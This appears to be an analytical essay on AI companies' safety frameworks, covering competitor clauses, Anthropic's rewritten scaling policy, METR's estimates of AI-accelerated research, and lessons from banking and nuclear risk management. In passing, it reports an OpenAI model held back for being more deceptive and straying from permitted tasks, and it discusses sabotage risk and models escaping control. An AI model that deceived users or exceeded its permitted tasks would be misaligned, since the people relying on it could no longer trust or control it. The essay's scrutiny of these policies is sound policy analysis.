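OpenAI's conditions are the strictest. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce that change, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, so these conditions may change.

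Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It reversed this clause in February 2026, when it also dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic now starts with more modest safeguards and, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), promises stronger ones mainly for models that reach the automated research threshold. If it has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection. For models at any capability level, it will also make a significant effort to copy a rival's safeguard if it is better and costs about the same.

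Because of the reversal, when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, its safeguards stay at the lower starting level instead of remaining high. Anthropic expects this uncertainty to be common. If two companies adopted the new rule, both might be willing to strengthen their safeguards if the other did, yet neither would do so because neither had strong evidence about the other. Published evidence about safeguards would help, and Anthropic says it intends to provide some.

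### How two careful companies can both loosen their safeguards

Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards with a strength of 100, and both follow a rule like OpenAI's: a company may reduce its safeguards if the other's seem weaker, but must keep them one point stronger than the other's. If both could measure perfectly, neither would reduce its safeguards. But companies keep some safeguards secret, so suppose each underestimates the other's by 10 points.

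| Step | What the company believes about its rival | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | 100 |
| A reviews its safeguards | B is at 90 | 91 | 100 |
| B reviews its safeguards | A is at 81 | 91 | 82 |
| A reviews again | B is at 72 | 73 | 82 |
| B reviews again | A is at 63 | 73 | 64 |

After four reviews, the two companies have lost about a third of their protection, and each still believes it is the more careful one. Neither has acted in bad faith or broken the rule as it understood it. The requirement to announce each change would at least let outsiders see the decline, and the companies might prevent it if they seriously tried to confirm each other's safeguards. But Williams and colleagues point out that companies lack rigorous ways to judge even their own safeguards, and that competition gives them a reason to think poorly of their rivals'.

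Accurate measurement would not remove the problem entirely. If a third company released an equally capable model with almost no safeguards, A and B could both use it to justify weakening their own safeguards, so the least responsible company would set the standard. If each company also considers an increase in total risk of less than 5% too small to matter, ten such increases across the industry could compound to raise the risk by up to 63%.

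### The case for judging marginal risk

A company can still have good reason to consider what its rivals do. Suppose 100 groups are each planning an attack, with a 1% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with an unprotected model. If a rival's unprotected model is freely available and all 100 groups switch to it, two attacks will succeed on average, whether or not the company protects its own model. Its safeguards would then annoy customers and cost money without preventing any attacks.

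The conclusion depends on every group switching to the other model. If 40 of the groups stay with A's model because they know it better or have never heard of the alternative, A's safeguards reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 2 to 1.6, and removing them would increase that number by a quarter. Williams and colleagues add that attackers may gain from using two models together, because one may be good at what the other is bad at.

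The argument is weaker still for accidents and loss of control. A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice harms more people if more people use it, even when a rival's chatbot is just as bad. If two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second company has almost doubled that chance. The increase would be smaller if both models tended to fail for the same reasons.

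Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but every company can consider itself the careful one. To limit the temptation to rely on this argument, Anthropic requires itself to make certain disclosures if it concludes that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. It must publish what it knows about competitors, explain how this affected the decision, and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report.

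Marginal risk is less troublesome when a company compares every model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as 2021 or 2023. The company can still separate the risk it adds from dangers that existed before, and a rival's carelessness doesn't change the baseline. It may end up paying for safeguards that no longer prevent much, but that is usually the better mistake because companies know so little about each other's safeguards. None of the six companies is known to have used a competitor clause to lower its safeguards, and Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

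### Why did the thresholds not produce agreement?

Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade people outside the company as well. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would show its evidence to other companies and governments and ask them to act too. In February 2026 it reported that this "did not play out in practice", although there had been some effect. It blamed its ambiguous test results and a political climate that favoured growth and competitiveness over safety.

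The evidence supports the admission, even though it helped Anthropic justify a policy with fewer commitments of its own. The laws that followed the frameworks still don't specify what level of capability is too high, and the long laboratory trial of biological uplift settled little. It is harder to say which of Anthropic's two explanations matters more. If ambiguity were the main obstacle, clearly crossing a threshold should have produced more agreement.

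Astra clearly crossed a threshold. Three weeks after OpenAI confirmed this, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting, and in November the company proposed shared limits on development. OpenAI also had other motives. It had suffered the Hugging Face incident, and it says that pausing work on its top models in September came "at a real competitive cost", which gives it a reason to want its rivals under the same limits. By early December the leading companies were discussing a common limit but had not agreed on one. Schelling's strangers in New York both wanted to meet, but Karnofsky doubts that AI companies share a goal in this way, because he thinks some of them would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

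The November proposal came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a set standard. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code excluded from training and reports its logarithm, called the loss. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

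*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' loss figures are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own code. J.P. Morgan tried to solve the same problem for banks with its 2004 spreadsheet. AI companies could do something similar by letting an outside body test all their models on the same secret text.

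Kaplan's other objection would remain, which is that a limit on perplexity would miss abilities gained after pretraining and encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of ability and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 gained its advantage after pretraining. Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. They could test finished models, including what the models learned after pretraining, but their results would be comparable only if they used the same tests at every company.

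## Have thresholds held when they became costly to an AI company?

For a long time, Anthropic could put in place the safeguards its thresholds required and still keep training and selling models, although the ASL-3 safeguards took a lot of work and annoyed some customers. Reaching one of the next higher thresholds might have meant stopping while rivals carried on. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, before it had declared any of those higher thresholds crossed.

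### What the old policy said about stopping

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to delay any model that was ready before its safeguards were.

The promise had gaps, including a clause about competitors in a footnote. Anthropic could also amend the policy, and had already done so three times. It had left the safeguards above ASL-3 largely undefined, so it was unclear exactly what a company that halted would need to do before resuming. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years.

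Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a company that stopped would have had a weak argument that others should stop too. Second, governments were showing little interest in restraining AI, and if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Third, no company could build the highest level of protection by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that RAND's top security standard, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

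The reasons are stronger together than separately. Anthropic could respond to ambiguous tests by improving them or by taking precautions while in doubt, as it had done with biology, and the policy already had a clause for rivals who carry on. But if a company can't build the safeguards at all, a rule requiring it to wait until they are ready means stopping indefinitely, on evidence that won't persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and outsiders would have found it much harder to spot than an open rewrite.

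| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a dangerous model | Do not train or deploy it | Publish the risk and explain the decision; delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required |
| Protection against theft by governments | Expected at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Write a case showing that misalignment risks are acceptable | No such threshold |
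| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The new policy also replaced distant requirements with a public roadmap of goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals and may change them, as it has already done with some. It reports that early discussions left it sceptical that isolated computer networks were feasible within one or two years, though it still planned to finish the first phase of that work. Anthropic now records such a discovery in a list of updates, whereas under the old policy a similar one would have raised the question of a pause.

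### The pressure to find that nothing had happened

In his account of the rewrite, Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. That could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he saw little public benefit in it. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to stop working under that pressure.

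His testimony deserves some caution because it supports the change he was arguing for. But few employees would admit this about their own company's safety judgements, and GovAI describes the same incentive. In the example of the line at 100, this pressure leads a tester to choose the convenient run, even if nobody lies. In February 2026, nearly everything about the automated research threshold was the kind of judgement call that worried Karnofsky.

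On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, and on 24 February it abolished that threshold. Although the timing looks suspicious, avoiding the threshold's requirements can't have been much of a motive. The main requirement was to write a case about the risks of misaligned models, and Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered much of the same ground. The next threshold up, for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, was much more burdensome, but no public evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 had reached it.

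A company can relieve this pressure by letting someone else make the judgement or by reducing its consequences. Anthropic mostly reduced the consequences, though it also handed over a little of the judgement. Karnofsky expects the smaller consequences to make the company more honest, since a Risk Report only has to describe the risk, not show that the company has met a standard.

### Was it a commitment at all?

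Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, replied that Anthropic had never committed itself to anything. He says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But he argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". In his view, whether Anthropic would pause really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, and the policy didn't state that condition.

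Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but says he never expected the policy to produce a large voluntary pause. He and METR had suggested in 2023 that companies include an escape clause, and he saw the first edition as a draft that would change a great deal. He thinks such policies work mostly through embarrassment, because a company that has announced a standard will try hard not to be seen missing it.

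Both views can be right, because a company that is free to revise its promise can still suffer for doing so. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year before it happened. Anthropic had to publish its reasons and face the people who felt misled, and some of them no longer trust its other promises. Suppose that breaking a public promise harms a company's trust, staffing and reputation as much as losing $1 billion would. The company will keep a promise to run classifiers if they cost $100 million, but it will drop a promise to stop work if stopping costs $10 billion. This fits what Anthropic did. It also means that a company will drop such a promise in exactly the situations where outsiders most wanted it kept.

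How much harm the revision did depends on who had relied on the old promise. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules applies only when people plan around what the policymaker will do later. One critic on the forum wrote that people had made career decisions because they believed Anthropic would pause. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples. Habryka described reliance on a larger scale. He said that around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between campaigning for immediate limits and helping companies write conditional ones, and he estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went into the conditional approach. Another participant thought he was exaggerating. If Habryka is even half right, many people did not ask governments for immediate limits partly because of the old policy.

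GovAI's two analysts began with a rather negative view and ended with a more favourable one. Of the three options they describe for Anthropic, they prefer openly dropping the promise to pause and offering something else. Anthropic could instead have honoured the promise and fallen behind its rivals. Or it could have kept the promise and later used the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

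They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a Risk Report that admits to a high risk and then justifies going ahead will not get the same reaction. They would have liked Anthropic to make less demanding commitments, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring board approval to release very capable models. They also complain that the company is still "grading its own homework".

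GovAI's verdict relies on its belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Karnofsky went further and wrote that no leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses over Astra in August 2026 are a partial counterexample, although the Hugging Face break-in also contributed and OpenAI released the model less than a month after the alarm. A threshold therefore held at some cost to OpenAI, but only for weeks and against a danger the company had just seen for itself.

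### One threshold in several wordings

Anthropic's automated research threshold is the best test of the new arrangement, because the company later crossed it. By then, the threshold's wording had changed several times.

| Edition | What the threshold required |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can fully automate an entry-level, remote-only researcher's work, and AI that dramatically accelerates progress |
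| February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | The same, with an explanation that it refers to progress in AI's overall abilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | AI that could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or an observed or expected doubling of progress, probably because of automation |

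The February wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy, but a calculation based on Cotra's analysis shows that the two readings the change distinguished differ greatly.

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold advance, threefold from computing power and threefold from algorithms. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold advance. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and this computing power matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the labour. Tripling that speed would require researchers to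 get nine times as much done.

Under the other reading, researchers only have to become twice as productive, which speeds up algorithmic progress by about 41% (a factor of the square root of two) and total progress by about 21%. Anthropic would have met that threshold long ago. Cotra estimates that its researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, partly because easy ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster. Staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

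Anthropic's explanation of its wording was fair, since "two years of progress" naturally refers to progress. Still, a reader of the February text could have misplaced the threshold by a factor of more than four, measured in researchers' productivity.

The July wording makes the threshold easier to reach in one way, because an expected doubling now counts and Anthropic no longer has to wait for proof. But it also requires progress to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, as well as double the rate it would otherwise expect. If average progress from 2018 to 2024 was 1 unit a year and the fastest stretch was 1.3, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.6. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that several simple definitions became more detailed. Detail makes it easier to argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold,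 but it also gives a company more grounds for saying the model hasn't.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was writing a large majority of the code for the company's products and systems, according to a news report on the trading platform Webull. Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were now too easy to measure further gains. It concluded that its models had not met the threshold and that the overall risk from automated research was low.

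METR, which had criticised the staff survey behind the February report, read a private version of the August one. The private version was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 for the speed-up, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

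Nobody has found an error in Anthropic's figure like the one in the spreadsheet behind the London Whale's losses, and the company's public sentence was consistent with its best guess. But the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 has no practical significance, even though only 1.97 falls below the threshold of 2. If the uncertainty around 1.97 was about as large as METR later found for a similar measure, and errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would have been about 46%. Readers of the public report could not have known that the company considered the question so close.

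METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it also says that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. An early warning should go off while the risk is still low, so a company that reports both that it may have crossed the threshold and that the risk is low would be using the threshold as intended.

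The episode counts against Karnofsky's hope that smaller consequences would make companies more candid. By August, crossing this line no longer required Anthropic to pause, yet the public version still resolved a close call in the company's favour. Crossing the threshold could still have embarrassed Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Anthropic had voluntarily given METR the private text that revealed the difference.

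### How fast is twice as fast?

METR published a second document on the same day, 5 November, titled *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company for the assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

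The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| One indicator from Anthropic's private August report, calculated by METR | 1.97 |
| The index, METR's main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
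| The index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main result leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true speed-up on this index exceeds 2, if the errors in its logarithm follow a bell curve. The choice of analysis matters at least as much as the statistical error. One defensible method gave 1.4 and another gave 2.9, so a company that wanted to stay under the threshold and a campaigner who wanted it crossed could each have picked a method that gave the result they wanted. METR suggests that the figure is lower with all developers included either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

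The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in a recent Anthropic document, to 1.9. So outsiders could not have settled the question from public information.

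METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. Anthropic's threshold, as worded, is double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, which would be 2.4. On that reading, the actual pace of 2 falls short of the threshold. Cotra reads the same figures as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it, because she compares the present pace with the earlier one.

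There is also an error in the opposite direction, because AI was already helping with research during the earlier period in 2025. If AI had raised progress by 10% in those months, a doubling since then would be a 2.2-fold increase over a world without AI. The policy does not specify how to handle either adjustment, and together they are larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and say when redactions affected them, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot see its reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up.

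Anthropic's reason is serious. A description of how a company doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same, and the threshold exists because fast progress is dangerous. But this is an odd kind of accountability, since the public learns what METR believes and has to take its reasons on trust. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR was willing to disagree publicly with part of the company's August report.

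### What crossing the threshold triggered

On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic amended the filing for its share offering to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace and on what it expected from its next models, and did not claim that its current models had already doubled the rate of progress. The words "or expect" in the July wording allowed such a declaration.

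The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop or slow anything, or to meet the stricter standards it recommends for the whole industry at this threshold. Those standards call for a strong argument that even government-backed teams could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe, that the company's own chief executive could not misuse them, and that training has not given the models dangerous goals. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow these recommendations on its own.

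What the policy does attach to the threshold is a list of plans and some duties to explain. Anthropic undertakes to

- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- find weaknesses in its own safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
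- report on all of this, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Work on several of these goals was already under way or finished. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April, and it completed the work on finding weaknesses in October. The company had set these goals anyway, and their dates do not depend on the threshold.

The outside review is the most substantial new duty. The policy requires one when a Risk Report both covers "highly capable" models, a term it ties to this threshold, and has redactions that would prevent an outside researcher from judging the conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version, and publishes an assessment of the reasoning and the redactions. Until November, reviews like METR's were voluntary. Because the company declared the threshold met based on future models, someone could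 still argue that no present model is "highly capable".

Anthropic must also discuss in its next Risk Report whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. Once the threshold is reached, the promises to delay that depend on competitors can apply, although Anthropic itself decides whether their conditions are met.

The same announcement would have had very different effects under the old policy. Version 2.2 had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Karnofsky wrote that declaring it crossed would have required Anthropic alone to pause or slow down. The company could then have stopped, used its competitor clause, or hurriedly changed the policy. By November it no longer faced that choice, because it had changed the policy more than eight months earlier.

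Critics can fairly say that the threshold failed before it was tested. Karnofsky could answer that Anthropic declared the crossing early, based on expectations, and might never have done so if it had then been required to pause. The timing gives this answer some support, but Anthropic also had other reasons to make the declaration. METR had just published its findings. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of a share offering, but nobody can sue over a cautious phrase in a voluntary report. And Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, as Brinsa notes, so evidence of dangerous acceleration helped the company's public argument. The declaration shows that Anthropic will announce a crossing when doing so requires little sacrifice and is partly useful to the company.

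### Two sacrifices without a threshold

AI companies sometimes give up money for safety, but in two of the clearest cases from 2026, no capability threshold is known to have required the decision.

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

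OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do, but the problem with GPT-6.1 was how it behaved. The framework may still have raised the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. The first Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and a company would struggle to argue that it had sufficiently minimised the risk from a model with similar abilities that deceives people and exceeds its instructions. But OpenAI said it held the model back because of a poor result in alignment tests, and it could have made the same decision without the framework. It also had a commercial reason to do so, since customers don't want software that misleads them and strays from its task.

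In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Those organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

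Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. Its old policy listed them only as something to keep assessing, and the February rewrite removed that mention. Mowshowitz thought it odd that the August Risk Report still left them out of its main threats. The company therefore made one of its most expensive safety decisions of the year about a danger that its framework did not cover. Publicity and the goodwill of the organisations it chose offset some of the cost, and it could keep selling its other models.

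OpenAI had a cyber threshold in August and, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, gave a small group the most advanced abilities first. This suggests that a company doesn't need a threshold to hold back a model when it can demonstrate the danger by having the model break into a browser. A threshold matters more when the company wants to lift the restrictions. On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI had to declare that its safeguards for Astra "sufficiently minimize" a risk it had defined in advance, so critics could compare the declaration with the definition. Anthropic may have had equally good grounds for its decision in June, but its framework gave outsiders no standard to check them against.

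## How far does the banking comparison carry, and what does it recommend?

A bank learns after each trading day whether its loss exceeded its Value-at-Risk (VaR), so it gets about 250 checks on its model each year. An AI company that estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe gets one check a year, and a year without a catastrophe is very little evidence of whether the estimate was right.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *p* every year. The chance of *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, *n* years without a catastrophe would cast serious doubt on that value of *p*. The largest *p* that passes this test is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is poor when *n* is small, so the table gives exact figures.

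| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance that still fits (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A bank that trades for 300 days, or about 14 months, without an exception (a loss larger than its risk estimate) can be 95% confident that its exception rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that its annual chance of an incident is below one in 1,000, an AI company would need about 3,000 years without one, and its models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout. The three years since Anthropic published the first framework rule out only annual chances above 63%.

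Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to learn from. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants reactor designs to have a theoretical chance of core damage of no more than one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can't observe a reactor for long enough to check this, so they estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. An AI company could do something similar with its safeguards. Suppose it expects one serious attack a year, which must get past three safeguards, and each safeguard fails against one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of a successful attack is one in 1,000. A safeguard that stops 30 realistic test attacks in a row has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about one in ten. Testing all three safeguards this way takes 90 tests, which can provide some of the evidence that would otherwise take about 3,000 years without a successful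 attack to collect.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance that the attacker finds one flaw that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator's password, the total risk rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependence, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Companies can still copy the banks' backtests for individual parts of an estimate by predicting how often testers will break each safeguard and publishing the results.

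### Units, revisions and recovery

J.P. Morgan could compare an oil desk with a bond desk because it could measure both desks' losses in dollars. AI companies have no such unit for comparing a cyberattack with helping someone build a weapon. Counting deaths would not be enough, because people don't judge harms by simply adding them up. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites an example from Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer and risk-analysis pioneer. On one common view of harm, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. A society may likewise dread one disaster that kills 10,000 people more than 10,000 accidents that kill one person each. Unlike a bank adding up dollars, anyone who converts AI dangers into one number has to decide how to weigh such differences.

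Banks also have less freedom than AI companies to change how they measure risk. A supervisor must approve the model a bank uses for its capital requirement and can withdraw that approval. AI companies revise their own thresholds, and some revisions are easy to miss. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic promised in its first framework to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A later edition dropped that promise but kept the promise to pause.

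The consequences are also more abrupt in AI than in banking. Basel's multiplier rises from 3 to 4 in small steps, and a trader who is 5% over a limit can sell the excess. An AI company can't easily make a finished model 5% less capable, and crossing a capability threshold has often meant a new set of safeguards or a halt. The company therefore has more reason than a bank to dispute the result.

The most serious difference is that an AI failure may be impossible to undo. UBS lost 20.9 billion francs in 2008 and survived, and regulators used the crisis to improve their rules. Nobody can reverse an epidemic or reliably recall a stolen model once thieves have copied it. AI companies therefore can't count on learning from their worst mistakes as banks did.

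AI companies and governments could prepare better for failures that people can recover from. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the frameworks concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Even if safeguards stop 99% of attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks will succeed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios. A cloud provider might state in advance when it would cut off a stolen model. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Few companies would volunteer, because they would have to commit money and staff to emergencies that may never come.

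### Are nuclear power and aviation better examples?

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account includes a warning to "beware the analogy". Some participants doubted that anyone could set probabilities for AI as aviation does, because AI systems are new, keep changing and have caused few recorded incidents. The systems are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to foresee everything that might go wrong. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

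The objection is fair, but early nuclear engineers designed the reactor's pumps and valves and could study how each one failed. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers train a model rather than designing its parts, so they have no blueprint of its internal logic. The next training run can also change the model's behaviour. Nuclear methods therefore suit the safeguards around a model, such as access controls, better than the model itself.

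Participants in Paris also warned against using the same standard for every danger, since cybercrime has a long record while AI systems acting outside human control are a much newer concern. They added that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more willing to borrow from other industries. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wrote in June 2026 that AI models should go through rigorous testing and auditing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and that governments should block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. The warning from Paris applies less to this proposal, because a drug regulator can demand trials and withdraw a product without first calculating a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster.

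### Do the frameworks fall short of ordinary risk management?

Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a research organisation, made this case in 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first framework. In ordinary risk management, a company first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then looks systematically for dangers, estimates the risks, reduces them to within that limit, and tells the people exposed what risk remains. A company that can't show the risk is acceptable has failed, even if nobody has shown that it is unacceptable.

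Campos argued that Anthropic had skipped the first step and gone straight to capabilities. In its framework, the company called some outcomes "unlikely" without giving a number, which could mean one chance in ten or one in 1,000. If such an outcome happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. Nobody could judge whether a threshold was in the right place, either. One proposed threshold at the time was a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree as effective at developing biological weapons as specialists. Campos asked whether a model that did this for only a tenth of them would be acceptable, a question that can't be answered without a stated limit on harm.

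He wanted an independent body to choose forecasters and risk experts, who would estimate how likely thieves were to steal a model and what harm might follow. He had already informally asked some forecasters and safety researchers about the yearly chance that a model at the ASL-3 level, as Anthropic then defined it, would cause human extinction. Several put it above 1%, with the highest at 5%. These were a few people's guesses, but we can't yet refute them from experience. Even at 5% a year, humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving the 19 months since Anthropic first applied ASL-3.

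Collman and colleagues wrote in their own capacity for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed five frameworks and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or set out a way to assign probabilities to dangers. Mature industries, they write, assume they have probably missed something important and allow for it.

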